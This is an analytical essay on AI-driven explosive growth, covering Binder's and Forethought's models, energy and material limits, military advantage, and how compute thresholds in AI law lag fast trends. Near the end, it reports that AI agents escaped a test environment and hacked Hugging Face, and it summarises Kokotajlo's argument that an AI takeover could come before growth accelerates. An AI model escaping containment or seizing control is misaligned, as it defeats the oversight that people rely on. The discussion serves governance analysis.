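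Growth models that economists already use give similar results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Even with no new technology, they find that growth would be explosive if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of chips and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything. Cheaper chips make the condition easier to meet over time, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

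Erdil and Besiroglu also cite a review of growth models by the economists Trammell and Korinek. The outcomes in that review range from a moderate acceleration to growth rates that rise without limit, depending partly on how easily machines can replace workers.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

The research group Forethought calls a period of such growth an industrial explosion. In its 2025 paper *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to begin after AI has automated mental work, because companies have less data for training robots and would need years to build millions of them. They divide the explosion into three stages.

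In the first stage, people do manual work under the direction of AI. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as well run, and that former office workers would double the manual workforce. Combined, these changes would produce a twelvefold gain, which they round to ten. An online forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen within a few years.

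A tenfold gain seems too high. The best firms do well partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the first two factors overlap. Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between average and top factories. Twice as many people working twice as fast would also need far more machines and materials, which are not plentiful at this stage.

In the second stage, robots replace human manual workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that it could at first double in about a year:

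- **From factories:** US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital, so it could copy itself in about two years. Working day and night under better management would shorten this to a year or less.
- **From wages:** a robot that works around the clock might do $240,000 of manual work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly adds to the cost, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, but free AI labour could halve that again.

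They trust the estimate from factories more. It is still rough, because the value that manufacturers add includes food, medicines and other goods that cannot be used to build a factory.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce faster. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar consider days or weeks a plausible limit on the doubling time of machines, since a fruit fly has a brain and can act on what it senses.

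The number of robots would go from doubling every year to doubling every week as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times. If robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot costs to halve after between one and five doublings of the robot stock. The figures below start from a doubling time of one year and assume that the growth rate rises in steps.

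| Robot doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time until robots double within a week (years) | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 64 times |
| 3 | 5.9 | 262,000 times |
| 5 | 9.8 | 1.1 billion times |

The last row is physically impossible for robots like today's. A million robots would have grown to more than a quadrillion. At one kilowatt each, they would need several times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. In the middle row, the robots would need about 260 terawatts (TW), roughly 13 times the world's present energy use. Forethought finds in a quick calculation that the robots' doubling time could fall below a day before Earth ran out of room for them. That requires costs to fall very quickly or robots to become much smaller.

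### Binder's maximum growth rate

The most detailed estimates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-part series by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The series relies on input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other, such as the value of steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. Part 1 combines the 2017 US tables, which cover 398 industries, with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

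Let x be a list of every industry's yearly output. If the economy reinvests everything it makes, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what industries use up in production, and Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital. B is the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital needed for growth at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that grows fastest. For that mix, 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix.

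In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing and data centres together would make up only about 2%.

Binder first treats labour as free and then adds one obstacle after another. Each row below includes the obstacles in the rows above it.

| Doubling time (months) | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with maintenance breaks | Every hour of the year |
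|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Part of output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The cost of replacing workers hardly matters, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, doing work that people are paid $30 an hour to do, pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, an economy running around the clock would double in a year and a half, before accounting for later obstacles.

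The table understates how much energy supply would slow growth. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. An economy running on solar power and batteries would take 18 months to double, even before accounting for construction delays and consumption. The row for costlier mining and energy gives 12 months for the same operating hours, so it does not include the full cost of giving up fossil fuels. In a later article, Binder accepts that an economy without fossil fuels would have a doubling time closer to two years than one.

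The doubling time also depends on how much people consume. An economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months. The last row of the table relies on a standard economic model of saving, but Binder doubts that any such model would remain valid in an economy changing this fast.

### Getting there from today's economy

The one-year doubling assumes that the right mix of industries already exists. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how the US economy could shift to that mix while people keep their present standard of living. The country makes too few machines and too little metal to expand everything at once. Energy production is the slowest essential sector to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital.

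| Growth in output of electricity and other utilities | Today's operating hours (years) | Round the clock (years) | Round the clock, half of output invested, half-year delays (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

With realistic delays and saving, the first doubling would take about four years and the next about two. Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save at most a few months, because people still need most of them, such as houses and shops. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year if factories worked round the clock.

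Even this path is close to the best case. A computer calculates it using perfect knowledge of what every industry will need, whereas real investors would build some of the wrong factories. But the calculation begins on the day that machines can do all the work, and companies would probably have begun to automate before then, which would shorten the transition.

Part 3 allows production methods to change but assumes no new technology. An automated factory needs no offices or canteens. Owners would also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years makes little sense if output doubles every few months. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machinery, so it now needs more capital per unit of output. Binder calculates that this shift has more than halved the maximum growth rate of an economy with free labour. If robots made labour cheap,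 factories could return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, without subtracting anything for consumption.

These savings are less certain than the one-year figure. A factory without people clearly needs no offices, but nobody has tested how cheaply engineers could build machines meant to last only a few years.

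### Energy payback time as a speed limit

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* deals with how fast energy production could grow with decades of engineering progress. The key quantity is energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as its construction used. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output went into making more panels, growth would face a limit:

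g ≤ 1 / energy payback time

doubling time ≥ 0.69 × energy payback time

A ten-day payback time therefore allows a doubling about every seven days at best. The doubling time can be shorter than the payback time because new panels start producing before the old ones have reached payback.

In Binder's model, current solar power has a payback time of 1.6 years, so it would take at least 13 months to double. The steel industry, by contrast, needs less than three weeks to make the steel to replace itself. Energy is therefore the main limit on how fast a solar-powered economy can grow.

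Most of the energy used to make today's solar panels goes into making them last 25 years outdoors. Binder instead designs a system to last one year. Its panels are plastic films coated with perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light even in a very thin layer, and machines roll them out on the ground. Iron-air batteries store power for the night. The system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, including the batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines.

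The improvement comes mainly from using less material. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires, so better chemistry could not have reduced the payback time nearly as much.

The factories that build the system also need energy. For the design with storage and long power lines, Binder's limit works out as

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. The 10.4 days cover energy that goes directly into panels, batteries and lines. The other term covers factories and machines. It rises with g because in a fast-growing economy each machine has had less time to earn back the energy that built it. The solution is growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

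| Design | Energy payback time (days) | Shortest doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and production delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km lines, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km lines, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Moving materials between factories adds further delays. Binder allows up to twelve days for each step of the supply chain and estimates that the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

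These figures apply to energy production alone. If energy were free, the doubling time of the economy in Part 3 would fall only from about seven months to about five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up with much faster growth but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains.

The design also needs unproven technology. Nobody yet makes perovskite panels of this kind on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. A payback time of weeks seems physically possible, but it is far less certain than a yearly doubling with existing methods.

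### Land and materials from 18 to 6,000 terawatts

Binder calculates what the system would need at 18 TW, close to the world's present energy use, and at up to 6,000 TW, which would use all the land on Earth. Going from 18 to 6,000 TW is 8.4 doublings. That would take more than three centuries at the 2025 growth rate, about 12 years at the maximum rate for an economy running on present solar power, and four or five months at one doubling every 16 days.

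Solar panels supplying 18 TW, the present level, would cover 0.3% of the world's land, an area about the size of Sweden. Covering a tenth of the land would supply 600 TW, or 33 times as much. Panels could not realistically cover all land, which includes farms, cities, forests and Antarctica, but leaving nine-tenths of it uncovered would mean only 3.3 fewer doublings than full coverage would allow.

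Some materials would run short long before the land did. The last column below follows from Binder's other figures.

| Element | Needed at 18 TW (million tonnes) | Needed at 6,000 TW (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 18 | at most 0.19 | about 60 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 541 | 6.3 | about 70 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 74 | 6.0 | about 480 |
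| Nickel | 4.7 | 1,546 | 140 | about 540 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 5,269 | 980 | about 1,100 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 361 | 95 | about 1,600 |
| Iron | 495 | 163,971 | 87,000 | about 3,200 |

Reserves are deposits that companies can mine profitably today, so they usually grow when prices rise. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other panel designs could probably do without caesium. Copper looks like a more serious problem than Binder suggests. By these figures, panels would use up copper reserves before covering a fifth of the land, while Binder writes that copper would become scarce only after they covered most of it. All known copper resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, would be enough for panels supplying about 1,700 TW.

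The table also covers only the materials in use at one time. Panels that last a year would need almost complete recycling, or the mines would have to supply the whole amount again every year.

Solar power partly avoids the waste-heat limit that Balbi and Lingam calculated, because the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway. But dark panels absorb light that bright ground would have reflected, so covering a large share of the land would still warm the planet. Land, materials and heat would eventually stop growth, but they leave room for at least five doublings, which would be a 32-fold increase within a decade if each takes a year or two.

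### Delays and shortages

Construction could be much slower than Binder assumes. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and grid connections for data centres can take up to ten. A simple one-industry model shows how much such waits matter. If all new capital takes d years to come into use, then

g = a × e^(−gd)

where a is the growth rate without delays. With Binder's rate of 0.79 a year, a delay of five years for *everything* lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 2.9 years, and ten years lengthens it to 4.3. Permits at today's pace could therefore rule out yearly doublings, but growth would still be several times faster than at any time in the past.

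Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth would be possible if the world could expand its physical capital by 30% a year. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. A rate of 30%, twice China's best, seems plausible if robots do the building, but nobody has seen it happen.

Chips might be a tighter limit. Binder includes the cost of computing in the model and finds that it makes little difference, because one server could replace more than a hundred workers. That figure depends on the brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers, enough to staff a large industrial country but not to replace the world's workforce. New chip factories are also slow to open, so computing could limit growth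 in the first few years even if it is cheap in the long run.

Some work may remain that only people can do. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general formula. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people and machines do the rest almost without limit, output rises by a factor of

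f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly tasks can substitute for one another. With f = 10% and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold. With f = 25% and ρ = −2, it rises only eightfold, which would be 23% a year if it took a decade and so would not count as explosive. A fairly small share of human tasks could therefore prevent explosive growth, if the share were hard to reduce and other goods could not take the place of what those people produce.

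Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether inputs that investment cannot easily increase, such as land, could limit growth. Because such limits have been rare in history, they first estimate a 40% chance that one would appear before growth became ten times as fast. They then lower that estimate because energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. Binder's figures on materials support their argument for the first few doublings.

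### Regulation and demand

Governments could forbid or slow full automation. Binder argues that a ban would not last, because the profits would be huge and any country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They note that England tried between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers took both abroad.

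The English example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading, but not how hard it is to restrict its use at home. Robot factories would be large, visible and dependent on land and electricity, so a government could regulate them more easily than software. A worldwide limit would be much harder, because each country would gain by breaking it. Erdil and Besiroglu compare such a limit with nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

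A lack of demand might also limit growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, so demand is unlikely to be the limit in the early years. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, and an economy that doubled every year or two would meet this demand within a decade of reaching full speed. Later growth would need other sources of demand, such as competing armies, data centres or people who want things that do not exist yet.

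Weak demand could also slow the start. In Binder's model, energy production would still double in under six years if people consumed 80% of output, but the model assumes that investors put the other 20% into exactly the right industries.

### Slowing growth since the 1960s

Economic growth has slowed in recent decades, even though computers improved enormously. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s but only about 3% in the 2010s, and growth in energy use slowed as well. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers all transformed daily life while American growth stayed at about 2% a year.

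According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years because higher output led to more people, who then produced more goods and ideas. In modern times, people had fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer meant more workers. If factories could make workers, higher output would again increase the workforce, and much faster than human births ever did.

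Sceptics doubt that labour was ever the main limit on growth. They argue that progress also depends on mines, power stations, instruments and thousands of other tools, many of which are close to their physical limits. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic since about 1950 without causing explosive growth. Besiroglu, who thinks explosive growth is possible, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion".

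Slow growth so far is weak evidence about growth under full automation, because the theory also predicts slow growth while some tasks still need people. If tasks depend on one another, automating half of them leaves output limited mainly by the other half, and the largest gains come when the last tasks no longer need people. Binder's tables partly address the point about tools, since they include the mines and power stations. The slowdown is a better reason to doubt that full automation is close, because energy use would probably be growing much faster than the 1.7% of 2025 if machines were already replacing most physical labour.

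### Possible speeds and likely speeds

Binder's growth rates are upper limits for a given set of production methods. They assume that machines can do every necessary task, that companies and governments choose to let them, and that investment goes where it is most useful. A user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made the fair point that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

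Better technology could shorten the one-year figure, so it is not a limit on all future growth. But that technology would have to be invented, tested and built, and Binder's limits for advanced energy systems leave out the years this would take.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in either direction because every model of such growth extrapolates far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it.

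### Industrial output and military power

A country whose output doubled every year might soon make more weapons than all other countries combined. Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy would need no workers to make arms and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small population would then limit a country's military power much less. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, also predicts an industrial explosion and argues that superintelligent AI would probably give its owner a decisive military advantage.

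The claim's premises are that one country automates first, that its output doubles every year, that others cannot catch up, that the first country can turn its output into useful weapons, and that rivals do not stop it in time.

A head start gives a large advantage if doubling times are short. With yearly doublings, a country that starts two years early produces four times as much as an otherwise equal rival by the time the rival starts. If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at four. With today's doubling times of about 30 years, the same head start would give a lead of only about 5%.

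However, yearly doublings would not begin at once. If a country with a quarter of the world's output automated while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would need two doublings to produce more than the rest of the world combined. This would take between six and seven years in Binder's model with half-year delays and half of output invested. A country with 3% of world output would need five doublings, or nearly 12 years at similar rates. Most countries would therefore not overtake the rest of the world "within a few years" unless they had prepared their industries beforehand.

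Arms production could rise sooner than total output. The larger country could immediately match everyone else's arms production by spending three times as large a share of its output on weapons as they do. Its rivals could raise their own shares in response, so this advantage might not last.

The weakest point in these projections is whether other countries could catch up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, so that a leading country's output would keep rising relative to that of smaller economies. But if the other countries traded with one another, they would grow as one large economy, and the leader would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if US output rose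 eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would be about 70%.

No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would at first greatly reduce the leader's output. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that loss for the sake of later dominance. It considers the spread of technology a bigger obstacle, because other countries could copy the leader's robots or pay to use its AI systems in their own factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling to other countries than by refusing. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block many of these sales. Forethought thinks an alliance that excludes its rivals is more likely to do this than a single country.

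A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is less worried about leaks, because AI systems could replace the people who now know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions would be hard to meet, because a small nation would need to import most of its materials and its neighbours would see the factories going up.

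More output also doesn't automatically mean better weapons. The notes for Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggest that twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years. This seems to be based on the recent doubling time of economies, which is about 30 years. By the same reasoning, Britain would be 90 years behind the United States, whose economy is about eight times as large. The actual gap is much smaller because technology spreads between countries. To hold a 30-year lead, a country would have to prevent its inventions from spreading.

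Production and military strength have also been only loosely linked in the past, as Japan's small forces and the American defeat in Vietnam showed. Automation could remove some of the causes of such defeats, including shortages of soldiers and public anger over casualties, but a workable political aim would still be necessary.

Nuclear weapons are a more basic problem for the claim. A country with ten times as many drones and missiles as its rival might still not dare to attack if the rival could destroy its cities. To be safe, it would have to find and disable nearly all of the rival's warheads or intercept them in flight. Mass-producing sensors and interceptors might make that possible, but the number of weapons alone does not show that it would. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would also have a reason to attack the new factories while it still could.

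A large country or alliance that automated first and kept its technology from spreading could therefore plausibly gain conventional military superiority within a decade. Dominating other nuclear powers safely would take much more than yearly doublings of output. Binder also warns that a government that no longer needed its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers could more easily ignore them, as some oil-rich governments already do.

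## How much time the trends leave for governance and safety work

Institutions can control a trend in time only if its warning time is longer than their response lag. Warning time runs from when someone notices a trend until it reaches a threshold. Response lag is the time institutions take to agree on a measure and put it into effect. At its present growth rate, world energy use would take about 340 years to reach the most that solar panels covering all of Earth's land could supply. If it doubled every year, it would take about eight years, half as long as governments took to get from the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons to the first treaty.

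### Doublings within a response lag

The world uses energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts (TW). Binder's all-land limit is 6,000 TW, which is 316 times as much, or 8.3 doublings. Energy use now doubles about every 41 years, while recent estimates for a fully automated economy give roughly one doubling a year.

Twenty years is a fair round figure for a slow response. The first nuclear treaty took 17 years, and armies usually needed 35 to 40 to adopt and master a new weapon. If the lag is L years and the doubling time is T, a response finishes in time only if it starts at or below this level:

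latest starting level = threshold / 2^(L/T)

| Doubling time | Time from 19 to 6,000 TW (years) | Doublings in 20 years | Latest starting level for a 20-year response (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 years (the 2025 rate) | 340 | 0.5 | 4,300 |
| 16 years (the 1950s and 1960s) | 133 | 1.25 | 2,500 |
| 5 years | 42 | 4 | 375 |
| 2 years | 17 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1 year | 8.3 | 20 | 0.006 |

At the 2025 growth rate, governments could wait about 320 years and still act in time. With a doubling time of two years, they would already be late, because they would need to start by the time the world reached 5.9 TW, which it passed in the 1960s. With a doubling time of one year, they would have to start about 12 years before the fast growth began, when there would be no trend yet to cite as evidence.

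A response that takes 20 years would be ready before this threshold is reached only if the doubling time is longer than 2.4 years (20 years / 8.3 doublings). A five-year response would be ready in time for any doubling time above about seven months.

### Rules fixed in absolute numbers

Suppose a treaty restricts new solar farms once world energy use reaches 38 TW, twice the present level, and its members need five years to revise it. At the 2025 growth rate, energy use would reach the limit in 41 years and be 9% above it five years later. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the limit in one year and be 32 times the limit five years later. By then, governments would have either stopped most of the growth or given up enforcing the treaty.

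Laws on AI already contain numbers of this kind, based on how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, are used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

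If training computation keeps growing at its long-run rate of about 4.5-fold a year, raising a compute threshold tenfold keeps it up to date for only about 18 months.

Epoch AI identified 33 models above the EU line by about mid-2025, and 22 more that might have been above it. Only Grok-3 and possibly Claude Opus 4 were above California's. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above California's line by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That number would therefore double about once a year. The number above the EU line must now be well over 33, since Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months. All these counts are approximate, because many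 developers do not disclose their training computation.

The EU line dates from 2023, when the largest known model, GPT-4, had been trained with about twice that much computation. Leading models now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If that round figure is right, training computation has doubled about every eight months since GPT-4, which is slower than the long-run trend but enough to put leading models at about 100 times the EU line.

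A fixed line also becomes too high as methods improve. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that rate, a developer could now match an early-2023 model of 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below both legal lines. By May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP. Raising the line keeps the law focused on a few leading companies but exempts more models with the abilities that worried its drafters. Neither line includes the computation a model uses while answering, which has become an important source of ability.

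### How lawmakers have adjusted the lines

The European Commission must amend the EU threshold when technical progress requires it, and it can do so without a new law. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, but by April it had not committed to a change, and such hesitation reduces the value of being able to change the threshold quickly.

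Each year, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Legislators still have to act on the advice, and training computation will grow more than fourfold between reviews if the long-run trend holds.

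Lawmakers have also added spending tests. Sacks objects that a proposed national threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage. A spending test meets much of this objection. California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, covers only developers that have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). But spending thresholds also go out of date. The cost of the largest training clusters has roughly tripled each year, so a fixed threshold falls behind by a factor of ten in about two years.

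Early signs of danger often do little damage, so a law that counts only serious harm will miss them. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but state officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53.

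California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that he had ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans after the rogue AI incidents. Two months later, the state recommended independent testing, emergency shutdowns and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, and the limits in SB 27 would apply from 1 April 2027.

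If SB 27 passes on that schedule, the response lag would be six and a half months from the governor's order, or two and a half years from the veto. At the long-run rate, training computation would double about once in the shorter period and five or six times in the longer one. A single state that is already alarmed can evidently move much faster than the countries that negotiated over nuclear weapons. But the bill has not passed, and hiring staff and developing tests to enforce it would take more time.

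### Output as an alarm

Some forecasters expect economic growth to speed up noticeably before AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten human control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks this is a poor basis for planning. The argument has four premises:

- What matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before any visible disaster.
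- Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and any large acceleration of growth in the next twenty years or so.
- The two may require different abilities. A system might be able to outmanoeuvre its opponents without being able to run a factory.
- The delays may differ as well. A new technology speeds up growth only after companies have deployed it widely, while a takeover might need only one system.

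Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth in world output accelerates, and that it would be a coincidence if the two came together. Kokotajlo's example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo admits that other historical analogies might fit AI better.

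Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, disagreed with Kokotajlo about the order. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and speed up growth before much better versions existed. The history of earlier inventions supports Kokotajlo on this point. Factories and offices needed costly reorganisation to benefit from steam engines, electric motors and computers, and growth could even slow at first.

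Recent data also support Kokotajlo's view. World energy use grew by only 1.7% in 2025, while the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every five months. Normal growth is therefore no evidence that AI abilities are standing still, though these figures don't show that a point of no return will come before growth speeds up.

Output and energy use are better warning signs for physical limits such as land. Suppose automated factories supply 0.1% of the world's energy and double their output every year, while the rest grows by 1.7% a year. Total growth would take almost five years to exceed the 4.5% a year of the post-war boom. The factories would then need another 13 doublings to reach 6,000 TW on their own, which would leave 13 years to respond. Tracking the factories separately from the start would give just over 18 years.

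A sudden jump, like the one from chemical explosives to the atomic bomb, gives no trend to watch. Warning of the bomb came from nuclear physics. For AI, warning might come from tests of the separate steps of an attack, which can show progress before any whole attack succeeds.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The amount of research that AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold and their efficiency grows tenfold. Once AI can do as much research as all human researchers, total research grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

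More research does not produce proportionally more progress, because discoveries become harder to make and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research would have to increase about 600-fold over a decade, or nearly one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, research increases ten-million-fold. They also consider a case in which slow physical experiments raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the increase in that scenario.

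If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would not think or negotiate ten times as fast, even with good AI advice. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. At ten times today's pace, a four-year term of office would cover 40 years of technological change, and a 20-year delay in responding would cover 200 years.

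The main objection is that research needs equipment and experiments as well as thinking, and a drug trial cannot run ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, software and simulation could make up for slower fields. They also expect AI to design much better experiments. The reply about averages is less convincing for governance than for overall progress, because a century of new mathematics would cause fewer emergencies than a century of new weapons. If fields that depend on experiments hardly speed up, governments might face new cyberattacks within months but still have years to prepare for nanotechnology.

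The 25-fold figure is also uncertain. The tenfold gain in efficiency comes partly from the falling price of matching an older model's test score, and a model that scores well on a test can't necessarily do a researcher's job. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that standard tests leave out long projects with unclear goals. But even a much lower growth rate would produce a large acceleration once AI could replace researchers.

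### Which problems can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems besides alignment (making AI act as people intend) are worth working on now. They accept the case for leaving others aside. If later AI systems are much more capable than people, aligned AI could solve those problems, and misaligned AI might take over and make them irrelevant.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
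|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Yes | AI would soon make early efforts insignificant |
| Nanotechnology and ways to reshape people's preferences | Mostly | They would probably arrive late, when better AI is available |
| New weapons, or a seizure of power by people using AI | No | They could come before AI that is able to help |
| Rules for space and autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting precedents now, and the last major space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
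| Agreements to share power and wealth | No | Rivals may agree only while nobody knows who will win |
| New institutions and trained officials | No | They take years to establish, even with AI's help |

Agreements to share power need to be signed early, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign. Before then, a country with a 20% chance of controlling everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, since the first part of such enormous wealth brings most of the benefit.

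But the winner would also no longer have a reason to keep such an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that credible promises are very hard to make and suggest that AI could help verify and enforce them. This help might come too late, after one side already expects to win. An early agreement would be more useful if it created something hard to undo, such as data centres and chip factories spread across several countries.

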